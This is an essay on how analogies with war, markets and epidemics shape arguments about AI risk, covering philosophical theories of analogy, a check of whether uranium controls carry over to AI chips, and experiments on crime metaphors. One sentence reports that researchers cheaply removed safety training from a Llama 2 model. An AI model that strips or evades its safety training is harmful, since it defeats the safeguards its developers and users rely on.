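# When Analogies with War, Markets and Epidemics Mislead Arguments about AI Risk

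## What is an argument by analogy, and how do AI risk arguments use it?

An argument by analogy infers from known similarities between two things that a further feature of one probably, or at least plausibly, belongs to the other. Doctors argue this way when they expect a drug that helped one patient to help the next, and courts do it when they follow an earlier ruling in a similar case. Warnings about artificial intelligence rely heavily on such arguments. There is no record of a society building very powerful AI, so people who want to know how dangerous it could be reason from things that do have a record, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, corporations and banks.

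An argument by analogy takes a conclusion from a familiar field, which philosophers call the source, and applies it to a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines a mapping as a one-to-one correspondence between objects, properties, relations and functions in the source and those in the target, though many items can be left unpaired. A mapping from nuclear weapons to AI might pair enriched uranium with advanced computer chips and leave radioactive fallout without a counterpart.

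In an argument by analogy, we reason that because the source resembles the target in certain ways and has some further feature, the target has that feature too, or something close to it. The conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. John Norton, a philosopher of science, gives two examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Galileo saw shadows on the moon that looked and moved like the shadows of mountains on Earth, and correctly concluded that the moon has mountains. He also found depressions there that looked like the beds of seas, but the moon has no seas.

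### Life on other planets

The textbook specimen comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* of 1785, Reid observed that the other planets circle the sun as the Earth does, take their light from it and obey the same law of gravitation. Some of them also turn on an axis, and some have moons. It was therefore not unreasonable, he thought, to suppose that living creatures inhabit them. In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments of this kind in two columns, one for each field. Reid's looks like this, with Mars standing in for the planets:

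| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| obeys gravity | obeys gravity |
| supports life | *so, plausibly:* supports life |

The rows show likenesses, which Hesse called horizontal relations, and the columns show vertical relations, which are connections within one field and are usually causal. For example, sunlight and the Earth's rotation keep its surface warm enough for living things. Reid's inference runs along the bottom row, but it depends on the columns. Finding sunlight and rotation on Mars gives the inference some support if they help to make the Earth habitable, but finding moons there adds nothing if having a moon has nothing to do with life. Reid described the likenesses carefully but said almost nothing about the vertical relations, which are the focus of most modern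 work on what makes an analogy good.

He claimed only "some probability" for the result, and he warned that people naturally think things are more alike than they are. He gave the example of ancient anatomists, who made many mistakes about the human body because they mostly dissected animals. But he also thought people often had no better method, especially in politics, where they reason mostly by analogy.

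The table should also include differences. In 1921, writing about probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the features that source and target share the positive analogy, and those on which they differ the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target; reference works disagree about whether to credit Keynes or Hesse with this third term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates all three with the old picture of a gas as tiny billiard balls. Mass belongs to the positive analogy because balls and molecules both have it. Colour belongs to the negative analogy because molecules have none. The way balls scatter off one another belongs to the neutral analogy, since a physicist has to find out whether molecules scatter in the same way. Such questions made the picture useful because each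 one suggested a hypothesis.

In Reid's case, the planets' different distances from the sun belong to the negative analogy, and life on Mars was a neutral item. The conclusion of an analogical argument always starts as a neutral item, and the arguer tries to move it into the positive analogy before anyone has checked whether it is true.

### Four uses of a comparison

People put comparisons to at least four uses, and an objection that sinks one of them can leave another untouched.

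The mildest use of an analogy is to explain. A teacher who describes gas molecules as billiard balls wants to help the class picture them, not to give evidence for the theory of gases. The theory would be just as well supported without the comparison.

A comparison can also show that an idea deserves investigation. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. He and his colleagues had previously seen that only with morphine, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. The similarity justified testing that guess, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this sort of plausibility as passing an initial screening, which distinguishes an idea from those that are merely possible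 without assigning it a probability.

To say that an analogy makes its conclusion more probable is a stronger claim. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds to that probability. Anyone who accepts such an argument should become more confident in its conclusion. The added support may be tiny, as with Reid's planets, or nearly complete, as when engineers predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through pipes. They can do this because equations of the same form govern the flow of an ideal fluid and the twisting of a solid.

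Analogies can also serve as policy templates: people dealt with that problem in this way, so we should deal with ours the same way. Courts have long reasoned like this. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because a maker owes reasonable care to a consumer who has no chance to examine the product first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair brought down a lift. Another refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts decided these cases by whether the injured person had been able to examine the product beforehand.

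Many AI policy proposals use earlier institutions or projects as templates. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The proposals she mentions include an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, a government effort like the Manhattan Project, and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics organisation. An analogy used as a template has to meet a higher standard than one used as a warning, because the original arrangement must have worked and whatever made it work must also exist in the new field.

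Hatz's main finding, though, is that many of the writers she reviewed do not depend on a close likeness between nuclear weapons and AI. Some borrow vocabulary from nuclear strategy to describe how AI rivalry differs. Others study a nuclear policy in order to draw a negative analogy, showing that the policy would fail for AI.

### War, epidemics and markets

Much of the argument about AI risk draws on analogies with war, markets and epidemics. The war analogies include arms races, nuclear weapons and the treaties that limit them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a recent position paper, uses nuclear arms control as its main point of reference. Its stated reasons are that the stakes are comparable and that people who work on AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. So the comparison serves partly as an explanation and partly as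 a template for controlling military AI.

The best-known recent analogy with epidemics is in *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay by Matt Shumer (2026), the head of an AI company. Shumer asked readers to think back to February 2020, when talk of a virus overseas still sounded overblown.

The markets family, the loosest of the three, covers companies and financial systems. *Metaphors for AI*, a Making Science Public blog post that surveys research on the subject, highlights a 2022 paper by Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton that proposes thinking of corporations as "slow AIs". The idea is that people already know what can go wrong when a large organisation pursues a target such as profit, and can apply that knowledge to an algorithm pursuing its own target. The phrase "AI bubble" also draws on markets, but it concerns the money investors have put into AI companies rather than the AI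 systems themselves. Somebody could believe in the bubble while thinking the systems safe, or the reverse.

The most famous sentence in the debate uses two of these analogies, epidemics and war. The Center for AI Safety published it as a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with other dangers to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

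Of the four uses, the sentence best fits the request for investigation, because it places AI on the list of risks that governments should take seriously. Pandemics and nuclear war serve more as a yardstick for that seriousness than as the source of an analogy. The sentence doesn't explain how AI might drive people extinct, or argue that AI probably could because viruses and missiles can kill on a vast scale. In Hesse's terms, there is no column to read down. Many readers no doubt grew more worried when they saw who had signed, but that came from trust in the signatories' judgement and would have happened even if the sentence had mentioned no other danger. On policy, the comparison indicates how high a priority AI risk should be, but not which measures to take. The preamble also fits a request for investigation. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that it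 presented the statement as a way to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to raise.

The press release around the sentence went further. Its headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", which turns a shared priority into a claim about the size of the risk. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that AI needed the same level of effort. These are full analogical arguments, with a source, a conclusion about what to do, and a vertical link that Hendrycks left unstated (roughly, that inattention leaves a society without the institutions it turns out to need). Signing the sentence did not commit a scientist to any of these arguments.

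### Maas's catalogue

People compare AI to many things besides war, epidemics and markets. Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, and sorted them by the aspect of AI that each one highlights.

| Group | What the comparison describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | what AI is | brain, black box, alien |
| Operation | how AI works | evolutionary process, agent, parrot |
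| Relation | how people stand towards AI | tool, animal, slave |
| Function | how people use AI | weapon, judge, the new electricity |
| Impact | AI's unintended effects | pollutant, black swan |

Weapons and nuclear weapons each have an entry in Maas's list of comparisons, but epidemics do not. Markets appear under "essence", with bureaucracies and democracies, as earlier "intelligence technologies". Maas also noted what each comparison leads policymakers to notice. Officials who think of AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will worry about races between states and about proliferation. If they compare it to electricity, they will ask which industries it will change and who will gain.

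Maas argues that comparisons influence policy at five stages, starting long before anyone drafts a law. They affect what engineers build. In the 1950s, Soviet Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the likeness between minds and machines, and researchers there came to treat computers as "tools to think with". The American defence agency DARPA, by contrast, later spent about $1 billion trying to build machines that think. Comparisons also affect which academic fields take up a technology. Legal scholars, for example, found it easier to engage with software once they saw code as similar to legal text.

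Analogies can also affect which issues reach the political agenda. Campaigners helped to get landmines and blinding lasers banned by emphasizing the injuries these weapons inflict, but had less success with "killer robots". Once an issue is on the agenda, the analogy draws attention to some remedies and away from others. For example, a regulator who classes AI systems as products will turn to product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development.

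The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the software as a collage tool that stores compressed copies of their work. Others replied that the software is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture but keeps no copy. On that view, training may not infringe copyright.

These cases are evidence that comparisons accompany policy, but weaker evidence that they cause it. Maas reports, for example, that the American military's habit of treating "cyberspace" as a domain of war, like land or sea, supported the creation of US Cyber Command. It may have, but the military's fear of hackers also gave it reason to create the command.

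Maas also holds that an analogy cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right about a frame, which only directs attention, but not about an argument, which uses the analogy to draw a conclusion about AI that can be false.

### What makes an analogy sweeping

Someone who draws a sweeping analogy applies a whole set of conclusions from one case to another because the two are broadly alike, without checking each conclusion. "AI is like nuclear weapons" can be only a comment on the size of the danger. It can also lead people to assume, often without saying so, that rival states will race, that the threat of retaliation will restrain them, that international inspectors could police the technology, and that governments should run the research. Each of these four conclusions rests on different facts about nuclear weapons and their history, so a similarity that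 supports one may not support the others.

When claims are bundled, a reader may accept the whole because each part looks likely, even though the whole is probably false. Suppose each of the four has an 80 per cent chance of holding for AI, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent.

An analogy can support a bold conclusion without being sweeping, as long as the conclusion stands alone and others can examine it. Admitting that a sweeping analogy is imperfect does not fix it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concedes that no historical analogy perfectly captures AI, which few people would dispute. But this concession applies equally to every lesson the paper draws from history, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to drop.

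## What makes it reasonable to carry a conclusion from one field to another?

It is reasonable to carry a conclusion from one field to another when whatever makes it true in the first field also applies, or at least might apply, in the second. This is hard to check because people seldom explain why the conclusion holds, even in the field they know well. Several philosophers and one influential psychologist have proposed tests to improve on the most obvious one, which is to count how many features the two fields share.

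### Why counting likenesses fails

In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein described a case that shows what is wrong with two rules of thumb in logic textbooks: that each shared feature adds a little support to an analogy, and that each difference takes a little away.

Achinstein compared swans with line segments, matching "has the same colour as" for swans to "has the same length as" for lines. These relations have the same logical form: everything matches itself; if A matches B, then B matches A; and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups so, by analogy, lines of the same length probably do too. That conclusion is absurd. The three likenesses are perfect, but they give it no support because none of them has anything to do with why swans flock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a rule that counts likenesses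 would need some way to judge their relevance, and that no simple rule can supply it, because relevance depends on the subject.

Textbooks tell readers to consider relevance but don't explain how. They also say that a modest conclusion is easier to support and that ignorance of either field weakens an analogy, which can conflict. For example, the philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument for life on other planets suggestive because its conclusion was modest, while Mill apparently rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

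Hatz found that writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons commonly mention that both can transform society, have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs and are strategically important. These similarities may be real, and they bear on how seriously governments should take AI, but they do almost nothing to show whether an inspector could find a hidden data centre.

### Hesse on causes and essential differences

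Mary Hesse, who devised the two-column table, also set conditions that an analogy in science has to meet. One is that, in the source, the feature we want to carry over must be causally connected to the features that both fields share, and we must have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. The swan analogy fails this condition because being the same colour doesn't cause flocking.

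Hesse also ruled out analogies with an essential difference, where the target lacks some property or causal relation on which the source depends. Her example is heat, which flows from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid would. For a time, scientists inferred from this that heat is a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and mechanical work convert into each other, so the total amount of heat can change. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so in Hesse's view the analogy no longer held.

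Hesse's causal condition is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path, noise and a smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, and Franklin asked whether it would attract lightning as well. His argument was a good one, but it fails Hesse's condition because he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, only that they occurred together in the electrical fluid.

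A ban on analogies between essentially different things is flawed because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. It is hard to think of a more basic difference in geometry than the one between a rectangle's two dimensions and a box's three, yet mathematicians usefully carry results from one to the other. Similarly, the fact that AI is software is critical if the question is whether a customs officer could detect a smuggled copy, but irrelevant if the question is whether a technology could kill millions of people. Hatz reports that critics often dismiss proposals modelled on nuclear policy because the two fields are too different. Critics who object that generally make the same mistake as people who draw sweeping analogies, because they reject a whole set of conclusions without checking any of them.

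### Gentner's structure-mapping

Dedre Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University, proposed in 1983 that analogies match relations and not the things related. Electric current and water in a pipe are a good example. A wire looks nothing like a pipe, but the laws that govern them have the same form:

- For the wire, voltage difference = current × electrical resistance.
- For the pipe, pressure difference = rate of flow × a constant that describes the pipe.

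Laws in two different fields can correspond, so that each quantity in one has a counterpart that plays the same role in the other. The central idea of Gentner's account, structure-mapping, is the systematicity principle: we are more likely to carry over a feature that belongs to a connected system of relations than one that stands alone. Gentner and her colleagues built this idea into a computer program that scores how well two descriptions match. If we treat the principle as a standard for good reasoning, it implies that a richer match between two systems makes an inference from one to the other more plausible.

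The systematicity principle can rank two conclusions in the wrong order, as an example from the search for life on Mars shows. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars is frozen today but was probably warmer about 3.5 billion years ago. Because present-day Mars matches Antarctica more fully, the principle favours life on Mars now over life on Mars then. But cold makes life harder to sustain, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so the extra match should lower our confidence. A purely structural score counts matching causes without accounting for whether they help or hinder.

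Gentner's later encyclopedia article, *Analogy* (2025), separates the two questions. It presents systematicity as a preference people show when deciding which likenesses to focus on. Evaluating the resulting inference is a further step: the match must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what we already know about the target, and sometimes it should also be relevant to the reasoner's goal. This position is more defensible, but it leaves out most of what we need to judge an inference. The inference that there is life on Mars today passes because it contradicts no established fact, but we still need to know that cold counts against it.

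Comparisons with history tend to be very systematic. A comparison between AI and the Cold War can match rival powers, secret laboratories, spies and treaties in one connected story. The connections make the story easy to follow, but they are not evidence that AI development will end the way the Cold War did.

### Bartha's two conditions

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts with the source and leaves overall likeness aside. His "articulation model", published in 2010, gets its name from the demand that the arguer articulate why the conclusion holds there. It has two conditions:

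- **Prior association.** The source must contain a clear connection between the features that both fields share and the conclusion. The connection can be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a strong statistical link.
- **Potential for generalization.** There must be no compelling reason to think that the same kind of connection could not hold in the target.

His example of rectangles and boxes shows how this works. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. Does it follow by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same total edge length?

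Bartha's method begins with a proof that, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are x and y and the perimeter is fixed, then x + y equals some constant c, and the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that the area is largest where its rate of change, c − 2x, equals zero. There, x and y both equal c/2, so the rectangle is a square. The proof depends on the formulas for area and perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and a theorem about where a function reaches its maximum.

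Each of these things the proof needs has a counterpart in three dimensions. A box has a volume, xyz, and a fixed total length of edge, so that x + y + z = c. Substituting for z gives a volume of xy(c − x − y), and calculus has a corresponding theorem for functions of two variables. The conclusion is therefore plausible for boxes (and in fact true), although they differ from rectangles in many other ways.

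Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, reduces the assessment of an analogy to two checks. Both concern the critical factors, which are the features that the relationship in the original field depends on. At least one critical factor must be known to hold in the target field, and none can be known to be absent there. If an argument passes both checks, its conclusion is worth investigating.

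This standard is easy to meet because a factor nobody has looked into doesn't count against the argument. An analogy can pass with one confirmed match and a long list of unknowns. That seems right for a scientist deciding which experiment to run next, or for a government deciding whether to study a risk. Someone who wants to use the analogy as a template for policy should resolve the unknowns first.

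### Norton and the facts of the case

John Norton thinks the search for such tests is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that each proposed rule lets in bad arguments, and that the conditions philosophers add to keep them out never suffice. Hesse's causal condition needs a theory of causation, and philosophers have several that conflict. Norton thinks Bartha's model has a bigger problem, because it allows many kinds of connection within the source and would need a theory of each one.

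An analogy can mislead us even when it rests on a causal connection. Ripples and sound waves exist only because a medium, such as water or air, carries them. Nineteenth-century physicists reasonably concluded that light, which also behaves as a wave, must travel through a medium of its own, which they called the ether. Physicists abandoned the idea of the ether after Einstein's theory of relativity.

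For Norton, the justification for an analogy is always a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains after seeing points of light on its dark part, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and watching them grow until they joined it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun in the same way before dawn reaches the plains. The fact that covers both cases is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows. Given that fact, the bright points must be high ground, and Galileo could use the geometry of triangles to estimate the height of the tallest peaks at about four miles. The argument hardly depends on the Earth. Norton points out that Galileo could just as well have used a person turning their face towards a lantern, so that the light catches the tip of the nose first.

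According to the Reynolds analogy, a fluid moving through a pipe loses heat to the walls by the same process through which it loses momentum to friction. If so, the friction factor divided by eight should equal the Stanton number, which measures the rate of heat transfer. Engineers could therefore estimate heat transfer from friction, which is much easier to measure. They tested the equation by measurement and found that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

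Bartha accepts much of this, including that no universal logic of analogy exists and that when an analogy succeeds, somebody usually does find a fact that unites the two cases eventually. But he objects that people often find this fact too late for it to guide their reasoning. Some nineteenth-century physicists suspected that atoms give off light much as a tuning fork gives off sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, which was what they wanted to find out. The idea failed, but it was sensible to test it, and Norton's theory can't explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on analogy criticizes Norton in a similar way, but Bartha also wrote that entry, so it isn't independent support.

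I think Bartha describes early research better than Norton does, but Norton's advice is better when the facts about the target are available. We don't yet have an established fact that covers both past technologies and AI systems far more capable than people, so arguments about such systems can be no more than plausible in Bartha's sense. We do know how companies make computer chips and what the chips do, so a proposal to control them should be based on those facts.

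### Controlling chips as we control uranium

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, about this comparison. According to *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), a summary of the exchange, Huang rejected any likeness between AI and enriched uranium as illogical. Both men run companies with a stake in the dispute, and accepting or rejecting the analogy outright does not settle which lessons of uranium control apply to chips.

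The first step in Bartha's method is to explain why those controls work. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium typically contains 90 per cent or more. Uranium's isotopes are so alike, chemically and physically, that separating them takes great skill and expense. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls this step the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Fissile material is also radioactive, which helps inspectors detect and identify it.

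Inspectors also know roughly how much to look for. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, which would need more processing. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, and some experts think they are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the uranium figure to about 3 kilograms. Either way, the amount depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, and a country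 that wants a second bomb needs the same amount again.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for treating chips in a similar way. It compares training an AI model with enriching uranium. Both are long, expensive processes that outsiders might be able to monitor, and both depend on an input few can produce. The paper also identifies where the comparison fails, so readers can check it one feature at a time.

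Chips meet the condition of having few producers better than uranium does. Sastry and colleagues noted that each sensitive product on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. A handful of firms dominate the design and fabrication of these chips and the making of the machines that print the finest circuits.

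Restricting access to a concentrated supply can also push buyers to find ways around it. Sastry and colleagues warned that buyers would respond to export controls by smuggling chips, renting them through cloud services or building a separate supply chain. Chinese developers already run some of their models on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that they can do without foreign chips.

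A chip gives off no radiation, so it is easier than uranium to carry across a border unnoticed, and many of the techniques that inspectors use on nuclear material would be useless. A large training run can be detected by its size, because it can take thousands of specialised chips in one building and an enormous supply of electricity. But an inspector who finds the building still doesn't know what the chips are computing, and Sastry and colleagues thought that monitoring the computation with the methods of 2024 would probably be too intrusive for countries to accept. Hatz cites a more hopeful study from 2023, in which Mauricio Baker argued that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

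The most capable general AI models need vast amounts of computing, but some specialised ones need far less, and there is no comparable shortcut to building a nuclear bomb. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general, but only 10²³ for those trained on biological sequences, because such models could help to design weapons.

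The analogy with uranium depends on a stable quantity, but better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, and better chips make each operation cheaper. If, purely for illustration, the operations needed for some dangerous capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, far below a threshold that once covered it. The equivalent for uranium would be the 25 kilograms shrinking to less than one.

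Sastry and colleagues pointed out that this affects old capabilities more than new ones. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the best models will still come from the few organisations that can afford the most chips. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, so Sastry and colleagues advised regulators to review theirs at least once a year.

The biggest difference between a nuclear bomb and an AI model is that anyone who has the model's file can copy it. Sastry and colleagues observed that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. Uranium becomes part of the finished bomb, whereas chips are used to produce a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Running a model takes much less computing than training it did.

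Publishing a nuclear weapon design has not had the same effect as publishing a model's weights, because someone with the design still has to obtain the fissile material. Someone with the weights has skipped the expensive step, which is training the model. They can also alter the model cheaply. In 2023, researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, have published their models' weights. Controls on chips might have delayed the training of these models, but they can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

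These checks give different answers for different conclusions:

| Conclusion from uranium | What makes it true there | Does it hold for chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the input slows the largest projects | Projects need a lot of something few can make | Yes, as long as the best models need huge numbers of advanced chips |
| Inspectors can discover a large project | The material and the plants leave traces | In part: large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
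| A fixed limit keeps a given capability out of reach | The amount needed hardly changes | No, because the computing needed keeps falling |
| Restricting the input prevents later spread | Every new weapon needs fresh material | No, because copying a trained model needs no new training |

The third and fourth rows fail because of critical differences between chips and uranium, which further similarities would not offset. The first row holds, but in a weaker form than the uranium case might suggest. Sastry and colleagues suggested that controls on computing may determine when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, but not whether it does. On that view, the controls delay access, and their value depends on whether people use the delay to build defences.

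Chips keep some of their importance after training, because running millions of copies of a model takes a great many of them. A small group can run one copy without many chips, so preventing this would require keeping the model's weights secret from the start. The history of controlling uranium is of little use in working out how to protect a file.

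## Do comparisons lead people astray in experiments and in government?

Bartha's method helps only if people ask why a conclusion held in the source case. Experiments suggest that they often don't, and that even meaningless resemblances can sway them. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed this with an invented international crisis.

Gilovich asked students of politics to imagine advising the American government while a large, aggressive country threatened a small democracy. They chose a response on a scale from staying out to sending troops. The crisis was the same for everyone, but Gilovich varied the incidental details. Some students read that the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, that refugees were fleeing in railway boxcars and that the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt. Others read about a briefing in Dean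 Rusk Hall (Rusk was secretary of state during the Vietnam War), refugees in small boats and a president from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson.

The students who read the reminders of the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention. For many Americans the lesson of that war was Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and war followed anyway. The lesson of Vietnam was the opposite. But the name of a hall is no evidence of what an invading army will do next, so it should not affect the advice. When Gilovich asked how closely the crisis resembled each war, the two groups gave similar answers, so the details seem to have influenced the students without their noticing. Still, the students had nothing at stake and little time to think. Officials who argue with colleagues for weeks might not be swayed by such details.

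### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether a single word could change which policy people prefer. They gave readers a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. The report called crime a beast for half the readers and a virus for the other half, but gave both groups the same crime figures.

The researchers had first asked 28 other people what a city should do about a real beast or a real virus. They wanted to hunt down the beast and cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. If readers carried these ideas over to crime, those who read it described as a beast should favour police and prisons, and those who read it described as a virus should favour schools and jobs.

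| Version of the experiment | Participants | Chose police and prisons: beast | Chose police and prisons: virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor repeated through the report, readers propose a solution | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the opening sentence, readers propose a solution | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Readers give a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a report with neither word | 236 | 64% | 65% |
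| One word in the opening sentence, readers pick an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the closing sentence, readers pick an issue to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

The third row suggests that the word has to describe crime to affect readers, and that thinking about a beast is not enough. In the last row the metaphor made no significant difference, although readers had seen it immediately before they answered. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people read everything after it, such as the report's remark that the city's "defense systems" had weakened. Very few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment only 3 per cent cited it, and most of the others cited the crime figures.

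Thibodeau and Boroditsky also reported that the metaphor divided people more than party politics did. It shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by about 8. This comparison favors the metaphor, because the larger figures come from the two online experiments in which it had an effect, while the party figure comes from all four, including the two in which the metaphor made no difference.

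In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky had readers choose from a list of measures, and again found more support for policing when crime was described as a beast than as a virus. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated that study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", to test whether the beast pushed readers towards policing or the virus pushed them away from it. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States.

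Steen and colleagues' first three experiments had about 250 participants each, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but probably not a small one. The fourth had 1,026. Readers ranked five measures against crime, and the researchers counted how many of each reader's top two involved enforcement. The average was 1.10 when the text called crime a "problem", 1.05 when it used "beast" and 1.09 when it used "virus". If anything, "beast" slightly reduced support for enforcement.

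In two of the experiments, people also gave their preferences before reading the report. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American one, whichever word they had read. Reading about a crime wave seems to have changed people's preferences much more than the metaphor did.

In a reply a year later, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) argued that one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, had changed in meaning. On a scale from 0 (pure social reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the original study did.

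Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from the largest of the Steen experiments with their own new experiment on 526 people. Under the old coding, virus readers chose enforcement slightly more often than beast readers, the reverse of the prediction. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, 34 per cent of beast readers and 30 per cent of virus readers chose enforcement. So the direction of the effect depends on how researchers classify one answer. Beast readers also chose jobs and welfare programmes somewhat more often than virus readers, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

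Their better evidence is a further experiment that dropped the disputed measure. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 61 per cent chose patrols, against 53 per cent of those who read the virus metaphor, a gap that only just reached statistical significance. Party now made almost three times as much difference as the metaphor, with 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols, so the striking claim of 2011 did not hold in their own later data. If the effect is real, it is much smaller than the first experiments suggested.

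Research on other political topics has found an effect in the same direction. Across 91 experiments with 34,783 participants, metaphorical messages were more persuasive than literal ones by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of each kind of message at random, the reader of the metaphor would be the more persuaded about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if metaphors made no difference. The average was larger in journal articles (0.13) than in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter (0.05), which suggests that journals may favour positive results.

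Metaphorical wording, such as describing politics with "battle", "fight" and "attack", had almost no effect (0.04). Metaphorical ideas that organised a whole message, such as describing an election as a game that somebody is winning, had an average effect of 0.22. Arguments about AI are often organised in this way. Somebody who calls AI an arms race usually goes on to describe rivals, a finishing line and the danger of coming second.

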